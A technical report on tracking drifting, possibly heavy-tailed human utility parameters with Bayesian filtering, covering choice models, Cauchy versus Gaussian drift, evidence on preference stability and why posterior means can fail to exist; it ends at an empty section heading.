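# Tracking drifting, heavy-tailed utility parameters with approximate Bayesian methods

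## What is being tracked, and how would an exact Bayesian learner do it?

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research on systems that infer what a person wants from evidence, chiefly the person's choices, instead of working towards a goal that a programmer wrote out in full. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented a technical report in which Nate Soares set out the problem that a machine does what its program specifies, which may fit its makers' intentions poorly. The main method in the field, according to *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function is a rule that assigns each outcome a number.

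The numbers that describe a person's wants may change while the system is still learning them, occasionally by a lot in one step. Learning them is then a tracking problem, in which the system estimates a changing hidden quantity from noisy observations. Statisticians and engineers have worked on this problem for decades, and most of the methods come from their work.

### Why keep a distribution

A Bayesian system stores a probability for every set of preferences a person might have, instead of a single best guess that it replaces after each choice. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, explain that this helps because early evidence is partial, and the set of preferences that looks most likely now may turn out wrong in a later round. In their test, a simulated traveller with one of 624 possible sets of preferences picks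 one of three flights in each of five rounds. A program that assigned a probability to each set and updated the probabilities by Bayes' rule correctly predicted the traveller's choice among new flights 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

The current choice, though, may not require the full distribution. If utility is a weighted sum of features, an option's expected utility depends only on the mean of the weights, as Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) note for the same flight task in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*. However, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent may replace a distribution over reward functions with its average only if it can never learn more about them.

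Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a game in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a human who may switch it off. Call the action's unknown value to the human U, and suppose the robot's belief about U is Gaussian with mean 1. If the standard deviation is 2, waiting for a rational human is worth 0.40 more than acting at once. If it is 1, the gain is 0.08, and a robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting. They also prove that for a robot that is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. The width of the belief therefore affects when the robot should defer, and also what it should ask. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have a robot choose the question whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most, which it could not do with only a single best guess.

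People seem to learn about each other in a similar way. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), participants predicted how others would split money. A model that kept a continuous distribution over the other person's utility parameters, and reweighted it after each choice, matched those predictions better than non-Bayesian rules and better than over 15,000 models that sort people into types.

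### The model, one piece at a time

Each option has a list x of d features, which for a flight might be price, duration, stops and departure time. The utility parameter θ_t is a list of d weights, one per feature, and the utility of an option is the weighted sum θ_t·x. Only differences matter in a comparison, so Δ_t denotes the first option's features minus the second's.

This is a simple model of a person. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* argues that the usual reward-function model distorts the empirical structure of human values, partly because it conflates the reward a person experiences with the value the person places on things. The objection applies to everything built on such a utility function, including the methods below. Even if they track the weights well, they can still misrepresent what the person values.

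The choice rule turns utility into behaviour. Let y_t = 1 if the person picks the first option and 0 otherwise. Then

P(y_t = 1 | θ_t) = σ(θ_t·Δ_t), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

At a utility difference of 0, the person picks each option half the time; at 1, they pick the first option 73% of the time, and at 2, 88%. This logistic rule is called the Bradley–Terry model. *Human-in-the-loop* (2025) lists it as common in preference learning, along with the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which replaces the logistic curve with the Gaussian cumulative curve. The rule here describes one person. It does not hold for pooled answers from people who want different things, and collecting more data does not fix this.

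Two pieces remain. A prior p(θ_0) says which weights are plausible before any answer. A drift rule says how they move:

θ_t = θ_(t−1) + ε_t,

where the steps ε_t are independent draws from a distribution with density q. The flight studies have no such rule, because their travellers never change their minds. *PEARL* (2026) takes the opposite view of real users, who in its account change fast when their circumstances shift and then settle. A hidden quantity that moves by its own rule, plus observations that depend on its current value, make up a state-space model.

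### Predict, then update

Write Y_t for all answers up to and including time t. An exact learner alternates two operations. Before the next answer arrives, it predicts:

p(θ_t | Y_(t−1)) = ∫ q(θ_t − θ_(t−1)) p(θ_(t−1) | Y_(t−1)) dθ_(t−1).

The integral is a convolution. Each possible old value spreads out into a copy of the step distribution, weighted by its probability, and the copies add up to a more spread-out belief. When the answer arrives, the learner updates:

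p(θ_t | Y_t) = P(y_t | θ_t) p(θ_t | Y_(t−1)) / Z_t,

where Z_t is the integral of the numerator over θ_t and makes the result sum to one. Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023), in *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating*, use the same pair of steps for sports players, whose skills drift and whose matches are comparisons. Without drift the first step drops out, and plain repeated use of Bayes' rule is left.

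Suppose a diner chooses between two dishes that are alike except that the first is one grade hotter, so Δ = 1 and θ is the diner's taste for heat. θ can only be −2, 0 or 2, and the last posterior favours 2. Between meals, θ stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two values with probability 0.05. The diner now picks the milder dish.

| θ | Last posterior | After predicting | Chance of this answer | Product | New posterior |
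|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.135 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.352 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 0.500 | 0.153 | 0.451 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.560 | 0.119 | 0.067 | 0.197 |

For example, the prediction for θ = 2 is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.56. The products add up to Z_t = 0.338, and dividing each by Z_t gives the last column. Z_t is also the probability that the model assigned to this answer in advance, so a run of low values suggests that the model fits badly. Allowing for drift makes the learner revise its beliefs faster. If θ had been fixed, the same answer would have raised the probability of −2 to only 0.28.

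The last column is the filtered posterior, the distribution of θ_t given the answers so far. The new answer also bears on the past. The smoothed posterior is the distribution of θ_t given all T answers, later ones included, and Kitagawa (2024), in *Enhancing Computational Efficiency in State-Space Models Using Rao-Blackwellization and 2-Step Approximation*, gives the backward formula for it:

p(θ_t | Y_T) = p(θ_t | Y_t) ∫ q(θ_(t+1) − θ_t) p(θ_(t+1) | Y_T) / p(θ_(t+1) | Y_t) dθ_(t+1).

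In the diner's case, including the new answer lowers the probability that θ was 2 at the previous meal from 0.60 to 0.31. A system that must recommend a dish tonight needs filtering. Smoothing suits someone studying a finished record, and Duffield and colleagues add that many procedures for estimating the model's fixed constants also need smoothing.

### Why the integrals do not close

The diner's table is exact because θ can take only three values. For a continuous θ, the recursion stays manageable if every update returns a distribution in the same family. This happens when θ drifts by Gaussian steps and each observation is θ plus Gaussian noise. A Gaussian belief then stays Gaussian, and the Kalman filter updates its mean and variance with simple formulas.

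When the learner observes a choice between two dishes, the posterior is no longer Gaussian. Multiplying a Gaussian by a logistic curve gives a skewed density whose normalising integral has no formula in elementary functions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes the same skew in preference learning generally, and replaces the skewed posterior with a Gaussian approximation. Without drift, the posterior could still be written, up to a constant, as the prior times one logistic factor per answer, but with drift, even the unnormalised density at a single point is an integral over every earlier value of θ.

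A neighbouring model, with Gaussian drift and the Gaussian cumulative curve as its choice rule, comes closer to an exact answer. *A Closed-Form Filter for Binary Time Series* (Fasano, Rebaudo and colleagues, 2019) proves that this model's filtered posterior is a unified skew-normal distribution and gives exact formulas for its parameters. However, the family's formulas contain a multivariate Gaussian probability whose dimension grows by one with each comparison, so after 100 comparisons even the normalising constant is a 100-dimensional integral. The proof also requires Gaussian steps, so it does not apply when the drift has heavy tails.

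### Heavy tails, and where they can enter

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a value beyond x shrinks like a power of x. *Emperical Study on Various Symmetric Distributions for Modeling Time Series* (2024) uses a family of distributions with density proportional to 1/(x² + τ²)^b. Setting b = 1 gives the Cauchy distribution, b = (k + 1)/2 gives the Student-t distribution with k degrees of freedom, and the Gaussian is the limit as b goes to infinity. For the Student-t, the chance of exceeding a large x falls as 1/x^k. The Cauchy is the case k = 1, so the chance of exceeding 10x is about a tenth of the chance of exceeding x.

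Near the centre the three look much alike. The table compares them at scales chosen so that half of all steps fall within ±0.1.

| Step distribution | Beyond ±1 | Beyond ±5 | Mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.5 in 100 billion | practically never | both exist |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1 in 215 | 1 in 25,000 | both exist |
| Cauchy | 1 in 16 | 1 in 79 | neither exists |

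Heavy tails can enter the model through the first prior, the drift steps, or the noise in the answers. In the prior, they allow that a person may care enormously about some feature from the start. In the drift steps, they allow jumps. *Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Estimation for State-Space Models Using the Non-Gaussian Filter* (2026) compares Gaussian and Cauchy drift steps. Kitagawa's *Non-Gaussian State-Space Model* links non-Gaussian noise to structural changes in the system and outliers in the data.

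The effect of a surprising answer on the belief depends on which part of the model has heavy tails. If the drift steps do, a run of surprising answers can move the belief far. *Exact Likelihood Inference and Robust Filtering for Gauss-Cauchy Convolution Models* (2026) instead puts the Cauchy part in the measurement error and keeps the hidden state Gaussian, and its filter discounts large surprises almost entirely. A yes-or-no answer cannot be extreme in size, so heavy-tailed answer noise here means a higher rate of blunders. Under the logistic rule, a diner with θ = 10 picks the milder dish about once in 22,000 meals, but real diners misread menus more often than that. After one odd answer, it usually takes a few more to distinguish a blunder from a change of taste. From here on, the report focuses on the first prior and the drift steps, and discusses answer noise only where it affects them.

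### Size and randomness

The logistic rule often includes a temperature τ, which measures how random the choices are: P(y_t = 1 | θ_t) = σ(θ_t·Δ_t/τ). The choices depend only on the ratio θ_t/τ, so no number of comparisons can distinguish a diner with θ = 2 and τ = 1 from one with θ = 20 and τ = 10. Rescaling θ also rescales its prior and its drift by the same factor. If τ can change over time, drift in θ becomes ambiguous too, because a person who grows careless makes the same choices as one whose preferences all weaken in proportion.

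Researchers therefore have to constrain one of the two quantities by convention. Stanley and colleagues keep the main utility weights between −1 and 1 and fit a temperature for each participant, which they treat as fixed, with no uncertainty. They admit that for participants who predict other people, the temperature mixes the randomness those participants expect in others with their own inconsistency. Merker and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector to 1 and multiply the weights by a separate rationality factor.

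Data other than choices could help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to answer, which it interprets with a model from psychology where evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary. A high boundary makes a person slower and more consistent, so response times provide information that choices don't. However, the method assumes everyone has the same boundary, which amounts to a common temperature.

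We set τ = 1, so one unit of θ is one unit of log-odds, and a very large value of θ means that choices are very consistent.

### The running example

The running example is again the diner, now with a single continuous utility parameter θ. There are 100 comparisons, each with a feature difference of 1, and θ undergoes Cauchy drift of scale γ = 0.1 per comparison. The prior is not fixed, because the weight of its tails is one of the things to vary.

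On average, half of the steps in such a run are smaller than 0.1 in size, too small to notice in a few choices, while about six of the hundred exceed 1 and one exceeds 5. The sum of independent Cauchy steps is also Cauchy, and its scale is the sum of their scales, here 100 × 0.1 = 10. In half of all runs, θ therefore ends more than 10 away from its starting value. With Gaussian steps of the same median size, θ would end within 1 of its starting value in half of the runs. The Cauchy diner may end up near θ = 10 or θ = 20, and would then choose the hotter dish almost every time.

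## Do preferences drift smoothly or jump, and how should a model say so?

Giving the diner Cauchy drift assumes that people's tastes usually change very little but occasionally change a great deal. The choice of drift model matters more here than in most tracking problems because a yes-or-no answer contains little information about the size of a change, so the estimated size depends heavily on the drift model.

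### The main drift models

In the formulas below, γ is the scale of a single step. The simplest model is the Gaussian random walk, in which each step ε_t is drawn from N(0, γ²). After n steps, the total change has standard deviation γ√n. The model assumes that preferences change in many small steps, and it does not limit how far θ can eventually drift. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which reviews research on how preferences change, cites dynamic ideal-point models from political science as an example of modelling gradual change. These models estimate the position of a judge or politician from a series of votes.

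A mean-reverting model adds a baseline μ and draws θ back towards it:

θ_t = μ + ρ(θ_(t−1) − μ) + ε_t, with 0 < ρ < 1.

The continuous-time version of this mean-reverting model is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. With ρ = 0.95, a displacement from the mean shrinks by half in about 14 steps, on average. If the steps are Gaussian, the variance settles at γ²/(1 − ρ²). For γ = 0.1, the standard deviation levels off at 0.32, while that of the random walk reaches 1 after 100 steps. The model assumes that people have a settled disposition and that departures from it are temporary.

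The third option keeps the random walk but draws its steps from the heavy-tailed family already introduced, in which b = 1 gives the Cauchy. It is called the Pearson type VII family, and its density, with the constant written out, is

q(x) = C/(x² + γ²)^b, with C = γ^(2b−1) Γ(b) / (Γ(1/2) Γ(b − 1/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function and b must exceed 1/2. A smaller b means a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails.

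Finally, a mixture can treat "no change" as a separate case:

q(x) = α δ(x) + (1 − α) N(x; 0, s²),

where δ is a point mass at zero. With probability α, θ stays exactly where it was, and otherwise it takes a step with a large standard deviation s. Changes then come once every 1/(1 − α) steps on average. Under Cauchy drift, by contrast, θ always moves at least slightly.

Comparisons rarely come at regular intervals. Duffield and colleagues therefore let skill evolve in continuous time between matches, and the same works for preferences. The scale of the drift grows faster with the length of the gap under a Cauchy random walk than under a Gaussian one. If the scale for one day is γ, the scale for a week without questions is √7γ, or about 2.6γ, under Gaussian drift and 7γ under Cauchy drift.

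With several features, the modeller must also decide whether the weights jump together. *PEARL* argues that real shifts are usually partial, as when someone starts to prefer detailed answers but still wants them to be accurate. Independent Cauchy steps for each weight fit this pattern, because a jump in one weight usually leaves the others almost unchanged. In the standard multivariate Cauchy distribution, the steps for all the weights share one random scale factor, so a large step tends to move several weights at once.

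### Why a Gaussian model smears a jump

In *Emperical Study on Various Symmetric Distributions for Modeling Time Series*, Kitagawa compares step distributions by their influence function, which is the slope of the negative log density, −d log q(x)/dx. It measures how strongly the model resists making a step of size x slightly larger. For a Gaussian it is x/γ², which grows without limit. For the Pearson family it is

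2bx/(x² + γ²),

which rises to a peak of b/γ at x = γ and then falls back towards zero. Once a Cauchy step is large, making it larger still costs very little.

Suppose θ rises by 5 within 100 comparisons. The table shows how much lower the log density is than with no change, if the rise happens in one step or in several equal steps. The Cauchy scale is 0.1, and the Gaussian has the same median step size.

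| Number of equal steps | Gaussian cost | Cauchy cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 569 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 57 | 33 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 22 |

Spreading a rise evenly over k steps divides its Gaussian log-density penalty by k, so a Gaussian model fits a jump as a long ramp. Under the Cauchy model, a single jump has the smallest penalty of the three paths compared.

The two models also respond differently to a single surprising observation. Suppose θ is known to have been 0, and a direct reading of its next value, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, is 3.7. The most probable step under the Cauchy model is only 0.02, which leaves nearly all of the deviation as noise. If the reading is 3.9, the most probable step is 3.3. Under the Gaussian model, the estimate moves by about 2% of any deviation, which is 0.08 in both cases. Repeated readings lower the deviation at which a jump becomes the better explanation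 under the Cauchy model. If θ moves once and then stays put, ten readings that agree with each other lower it to just under 1.

### Kitagawa's comparison

Kitagawa tried these step distributions on 500 artificial readings of a hidden trend, with at least three visible jumps. Each reading was the trend plus Gaussian noise. For each distribution, he chose the noise variance and step scale that made the data most probable, and he computed the filtered and smoothed posteriors numerically. He compared the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is −2 times the log-likelihood plus 2 for each fitted parameter, so a lower AIC is better.

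| Step distribution | Log-likelihood | AIC | Jumps found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −748.5 | 1501.0 | none |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | −748.0 | 1499.9 | trend much like the Gaussian one |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | −747.3 | 1498.6 | one |
| Cauchy | −742.2 | 1488.3 | three |
| Pearson type VII, b fitted (0.78) | −741.9 | 1489.8 | three |
| Narrow Gaussian and wide Gaussian | −741.8 | 1489.5 | three |
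| No change and uniform on ±4 | −743.3 | 1490.6 | three |
| No change and wide Gaussian | −741.9 | 1487.9 | three |

The data are about 570 times more probable under the fitted Cauchy model than under the fitted Gaussian one. The Gaussian model fits worse because a scale large enough to allow a few jumps also implies considerable movement at every reading. Its median step is 0.075, compared with 0.006 for the Cauchy model, so its trend wavers throughout and still misses the jumps. The Student-t model with 5 degrees of freedom detects only the jump near reading 250. The Pearson models with b = 1 or less also detect the jumps near 100 and 350, and their trend is smooth elsewhere.

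Moderately heavy tails are therefore not enough on these data. Fit improves steadily as b falls towards 1, and below 1 it hardly changes. The printed AIC of 1490.4 for b = 2 seems to break this pattern, but it omits the penalty for the two parameters. With the penalty, the log-likelihood of −745.2 gives an AIC of 1494.4.

The mixture of no change and a wide Gaussian has the lowest AIC in the table, with an estimated 99% chance of no change at each reading. But its AIC is only 0.5 lower than the Cauchy's, and Kitagawa does not treat a difference of less than 2 as clear superiority. He also fixed the variance of the wide Gaussian at 4 in advance. Fitting it would have added 2 to the AIC, less any improvement from a better width. He found estimation with mixtures relatively unstable and considers the Pearson family and an extended version of the Laplace more reliable for general use.

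Kitagawa ranked the models on a single artificial series with jumps in it, which favours models that allow jumps. More importantly for preference learning, his data were direct readings of the hidden value, not choices. By Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an observation lets us estimate a parameter, one of his readings gives as much information as about 4 comparisons when θ is 0, 22 when θ is 3 and 150 when θ is 5. A run of choices can quickly show that θ has become large while leaving its size very uncertain, so his ranking may not hold for choice data.

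Votes are closer to comparisons. *Exploring the Dynamics of Latent Variable Models* (Reuning, Kenwick and Fariss, 2019) fitted a robust dynamic model, with Student-t steps instead of Gaussian ones, to data that included judges' votes. The model revealed shocks in voting patterns that the standard dynamic model had missed. In simulations, it did better than the standard model when the hidden trait changed rapidly and equally well when there was no volatility. Moderately heavy tails therefore did little harm in the simulations where they weren't needed, but this doesn't show that Cauchy tails would be equally harmless.

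### What happens when people answer twice

To see whether preferences drift, researchers have to ask people again, but people answer inconsistently even when their preferences stay the same. Under the logistic rule, someone with a fixed utility difference of 1 between two options will give different answers 39% of the time when asked the same question twice. At a difference of 2, the rate is still 21%.

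In *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023), people chose between the same pairs of lotteries on two occasions. Over 30% of people changed their answer in more than half of the 91 pairs, although the majority choice changed in only four. Under a logistic choice rule, a constant utility difference of about 1.5 would produce 30% reversals without any drift. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) found that people's answers to repeated moral comparisons were less stable in scenarios they found difficult. Fixed preferences would produce this pattern too, since the logistic rule gives the most reversals when the options have nearly equal utility.

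Inconsistency can appear even within a single trial. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people talked to four language models side by side, then rated and ranked the conversations. The favourite by rating matched the favourite by ranking only 68.8% of the time.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 scientists to rate the same research idea twice, with a median gap of 23 days. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a 0–10 scale, which was not statistically significant. Individual ratings were so noisy that only a change of more than about 4.4 points could be confidently distinguished from noise. Despite the title, these ratings give little evidence of drift. They also estimated how much weight the scientists put on criteria such as originality and clarity, which is close to a utility parameter, and found the weights stable.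 But they estimated one set of weights for the whole group, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for jumps. It surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. At each survey, participants named a new experience they had planned, chose six preferences it might affect and rated them on a seven-point scale. They rated the same six again two weeks later. The table covers 470 events that took place or were under way. Its middle column gives the share of events after which two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least the stated amount.

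| Ratings moved by at least | Share of events | Expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 86% |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 50% |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 0.1% |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the ratings were as noisy, relative to the length of the scale, as those of Zhang's scientists, with independent Gaussian errors. On those assumptions, noise could account for all the small changes but not the large ones. We would expect this pattern if most preferences hardly changed and a few jumped, but also if a minority of answers were careless or a minority of people were much less consistent than the rest. Changes on a seven-point scale also cannot exceed 6, so we cannot tell a Cauchy tail from a lighter one.

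A verdict may also change because the person has learned more about the option, even if their preferences have stayed the same. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people often revised their ratings of a language model's answers, especially for accuracy and relevance, after acting on the answers and learning more about them. In the model's notation, their estimate of the features x changed while θ may have stayed the same, but a system given only the verdicts would record drift in θ.

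### Do the changes last?

In a random walk of any kind, every step is permanent. Whether changes in people's preferences are permanent is a separate question from how large they are.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, tested this on the General Social Survey, in which the same Americans answered the same questions three times, about two years apart. In one model, each answer is a fixed personal baseline plus a temporary deviation. In the rival model, part of the last answer's deviation carries over into the next:

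y_t = α_t + ρ y_(t−1) + U + e_t,

where U belongs to the person, α_t to the survey round, and e_t is a new disturbance. If ρ is zero, nothing carries over. Across 536 combinations of question and panel, the settled model fitted better in 71% and the model with lasting change in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. The three questions that favoured lasting change in every panel were about reading newspapers, going to bars and having a gun at home.

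Stated preferences about AI also look stable. Kirk and colleagues showed 530 people the descriptions they had written about two years earlier of how they wanted AI models to behave, and 92.0% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. It is easy to agree with one's own words, though, and 46.8% edited the text when given the option, mostly making small changes.

*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) argues that the case for stability rests on short panels, and that longer panels increasingly show attitudes changing after major life transitions. Vaisey and Kiley themselves accept that settled attitudes can shift durably when circumstances change, mainly in response to large public events. Their method also cannot estimate what share of people changed.

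### The case against heavy tails

If most deviations are temporary, a Cauchy random walk misdescribes people, because it treats a passing mood as a permanent change and lets θ grow without limit. In the running example, the median distance of θ from its starting value grows from 10 after 100 comparisons to 100 after 1,000. Values that large imply more consistent choices than any real diner makes, so a model with a baseline or a bound seems more plausible over long periods.

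The evidence also covers changes over weeks and years, whereas a system may ask a hundred questions in an hour. Nothing in these studies suggests that people's preferences change much within such a session, apart from the effect of choosing. *Constructive Alignment* notes that making a choice can alter the preference behind it, mostly when that preference was already weak or uncertain. None of the four drift models allows for this, because their drift steps are independent of the answers.

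However, the survey panels are stronger evidence against steady Gaussian drift than against rare jumps. Under a jump model, one person in fifty might change their mind for good while the others don't move, and the panel would still look settled on average. The main problem with the Cauchy walk is that its spread grows without limit, which a modeller can fix while keeping the jumps. One way is to use Cauchy steps in the mean-reverting model. The long-run distribution of θ is then a Cauchy around μ with a fixed scale of γ/(1 − ρ), which is 2 for γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.95. Another is to use a mixture in which θ usually stays the same but occasionally takes a fresh value from the prior.

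The two options differ on what happens after a jump. With mean reversion, the model predicts that a diner who has permanently gone off spicy food will soon start to like it again. With the mixture, the new taste lasts until the next jump, so a week of stomach trouble can look like a new preference. Which error is more common depends on how often real changes last. Vaisey and Kiley point out that finding this out takes at least three rounds of answers, and the lottery study had two.

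## What do heavy tails do to the exact posterior?

The predict-and-update recursion always returns a normalized distribution, but that distribution may not have a mean. The mean of θ exists only if the integral of |θ| times the density is finite. If the density falls off like 1/θ², the integrand falls off like 1/|θ|, and the integral diverges logarithmically. Cauchy priors and Cauchy drift steps both have such tails, so whether the posterior has a mean depends on how much the likelihood of the observed answers shrinks them.

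### Preferences that stay fixed

For preferences without drift, *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (Ghosh, Li and Mitra, 2015) proves when the posterior mean exists. The paper studies logistic regression with an independent Cauchy prior on each coefficient. The coefficients correspond to the weights θ and the predictors to the feature differences Δ. A coefficient's posterior mean exists if and only if its predictor is not a "solitary separator", meaning one that alone sorts the answers without error, with zero as the dividing line. The paper's model includes an intercept, which the comparison model lacks, but the proof also works without one.

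Suppose the diner now cares about heat and price. The table gives the features of the chosen dish minus those of the rejected dish.

| Meal | Heat difference | Price difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | +2 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 |

In this layout, a feature is a solitary separator if its column never changes sign. Heat is a solitary separator after three meals, because the diner has always picked the hotter dish. Those choices stay probable however large the weight on heat becomes, so the weight's posterior keeps the right tail of its prior and has no mean. The weight on price does have a posterior mean. At meal 4 the diner picks the milder, cheaper dish, and from then on both weights have posterior means.

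Some weights still predict all four answers correctly, such as 1 on heat and −0.7 on price, or any positive multiple of that pair. This is complete separation, and it rules out a finite maximum-likelihood estimate. The posterior means exist anyway, because a huge weight on heat fits meal 4 only if the weight on price is also huge and negative. Under independent priors, two extreme values together are rarer than one, so the tail of the heat weight's density falls as 1/θ³ instead of 1/θ².

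Ghosh and colleagues prove that under a multivariate Cauchy prior, where large weights tend to occur together, no weight has a posterior mean when the data are completely separated. So after meal 4, both weights have posterior means under independent Cauchy priors, but neither does under the multivariate prior.

With a single feature, heat is a solitary separator whenever the diner always picks the hotter dish or always picks the milder one. This is common early on. A diner with a fixed θ of 3 has a 62% chance of picking the hotter dish ten times in a row. In ordinary regression, an analyst can sometimes remove the problem by centring the predictor. Ghosh and colleagues give an example with 100 observations in which recoding a 0/1 predictor as −0.5/+0.5 makes the posterior mean exist. Centring doesn't work for comparisons, because a difference of zero already means the two dishes are equally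 hot.

They also sampled from the posterior for 30 simulated observations with a solitary separator, using a Gibbs sampler, which redraws one group of unknowns at a time while holding the rest fixed. After a million draws, the running average of the separator's coefficient was clearly diverging. The average of the other coefficient, whose posterior mean exists, had not settled either. On a second data set, with complete separation but no solitary separator, draws under Cauchy priors stayed correlated over very many iterations. Stan, a program whose sampler makes longer moves, removed most of that correlation, but the extreme values remained because they are part of the posterior itself.

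Priors with lighter tails gave more moderate estimates. Ghosh and colleagues fitted 80 heart scans with 22 yes-or-no features, two of them involved in separation. The posterior mean of one of those two coefficients was 10.02 under Cauchy priors, 3.24 under Student-t priors with 7 degrees of freedom and 2.73 under Gaussian priors. Part of the gap arises because the Cauchy prior was also wider. All three priors had a scale of 2.5, which puts half the probability within ±2.5 for a Cauchy but within ±1.7 for a Gaussian. Predictions for 187 further scans hardly differed, with mean squared errors of 0.172, 0.165 and 0.163 respectively. On a data set without separation, the three priors predicted about equally well. Ghosh and colleagues recommend Gaussian priors when the data are separable, or the Student-t with 7 degrees of freedom where robustness matters, and still consider the Cauchy a good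 default otherwise.

### Derivation: one parameter with Cauchy drift

The theorem covers coefficients that never change. When they drift, the result follows from the recursion. The table gives the order of each tail for one utility parameter with Cauchy steps of scale γ and one comparison per step with Δ = 1.

| Belief about θ_t | Right tail | Left tail | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 1/θ² | 1/θ² | no | no |
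| After the diner picks the hotter dish | 1/θ² | exponential | no | no |
| After one hotter and one milder choice in the same step | exponential | exponential | yes | yes |
| Smoothed: hotter choice at t, milder choice later | 1/θ³ | exponential | yes | no |

Start with the prediction. Choose K large enough that the last posterior puts at least half its probability between −K and K. If θ lies beyond K in either direction, every old value in that range is at most 2|θ| away from it, so the density of the step needed to reach θ is at least γ/(π(4θ² + γ²)). Averaging over the old values gives

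p(θ_t = θ | Y_(t−1)) ≥ γ / (2π(4θ² + γ²)).

This holds regardless of the earlier answers. If the first prior's tails are no heavier than a Cauchy's, the density is also at most of order 1/θ², so its tails are exactly of that order.

Suppose the diner picks the hotter dish. The probability of that choice, σ(θ), is at least 1/2 for every positive θ, and the normalising constant Z_t is at most 1. The posterior density is therefore at least half the predictive density for positive θ, and the integral of θ times the posterior density diverges there. For negative θ, σ(θ) is smaller than e^(−|θ|), which makes that tail exponentially thin. If the diner picks the milder dish, the two sides swap. One tail of order 1/θ² therefore remains after every comparison, so the filtered mean never exists.

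Some textbooks call a mean infinite, rather than non-existent, when only one side of the integral diverges. By that definition, the diner's mean taste for heat is plus infinity after every hotter choice and minus infinity after every milder one, even if the previous 99 choices were all the opposite.

Two opposite answers in the same step multiply the predictive density by σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)), which is below e^(−|θ|) on both sides, so all moments exist until the next drift step. But a system can't count on getting such a pair, because a diner with θ = 5 gives different answers to the same question asked twice only 1.3% of the time. If the diner also blunders, picking at random in a share λ of meals, neither answer ever has a probability below λ/2, so no number of answers removes either tail. When Ghosh and colleagues extend their theorem to other choice rules, they add a condition on how fast the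 probability of a contrary answer must fall, and a constant blunder rate violates it.

For the smoothed posterior, suppose the diner picks the hotter dish at time t and the milder one at t + 1. The learner multiplies the filtered density of θ_t by the probability of the later answer given θ_t. If θ_t has a large value θ, the milder choice is plausible only if the parameter then fell by roughly θ or more in one step. A Cauchy step does this with probability of about γ/(πθ), so

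p(θ_t = θ | Y_(t+1)) is of order (1/θ²) × (1/θ) = 1/θ³.

The integral of θ × 1/θ³ converges, while the integral of θ² × 1/θ³ again behaves like ∫ dθ/θ and diverges, so the smoothed posterior has a finite mean but no finite variance. As in the example with heat and price, an extreme value now requires two rare events, here a jump up and a jump back down. If the contrary answer comes k steps later, the jump back down can happen at any of those k steps, which changes the tail's constant factor but not its order. Further contrary answers don't thin the tail either, because a single jump back down explains them all.

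When there are several features and the weights take independent Cauchy steps, each weight's posterior keeps one tail of order 1/θ² if the options in the latest comparison differed in that weight's feature, and both tails if they did not.

### What goes wrong in a decision

Tsvilodub and colleagues observe that choosing between options requires only the mean of the weights, which holds only if that mean exists. Under Cauchy drift it doesn't, and the posterior expected utility of an option is undefined. If infinite means are allowed, then after a hotter choice the system would give up any amount of anything else to serve the hotter dish, and after the next milder choice it would do the same to serve the milder one. If the weight on heat has mean plus infinity and the weight on price has mean minus infinity, the expected utility of a hot, expensive dish is still undefined.

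A program that averages posterior samples will return a number even when the posterior mean is infinite. Suppose the diner's θ was known to be 0, then took one Cauchy step of scale 0.1, and the diner picked the hotter dish. The posterior median is then 0.02, and the density in the right tail is about 0.064/θ². The largest of N independent samples is typically about 0.09N, so that one sample adds about 0.09 to the average. In one run in twenty it adds more than 1.2, whether the run has a thousand samples or a million.

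Daly, Hess and Train (2012), in *Assuring finite moments for willingness to pay in random coefficients models*, showed the same problem in transport economics. The money value of an hour of travel time is the weight on time divided by the weight on cost, so it has no finite mean if the cost weight is too likely to fall very close to zero. They simulated the value ten times with ten million draws each. With a uniform distribution for the cost weight, the ten averages centred on £60 an hour with a standard deviation of £14, although the true mean is infinite. With a triangular distribution, which gives a finite mean, they centred on £8.32 with a standard deviation of one penny. An analyst who runs the simulation only once, as most do, sees a finite and perhaps reasonable figure and has no reason to suspect that the true mean is infinite.

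### Remedies that change the belief

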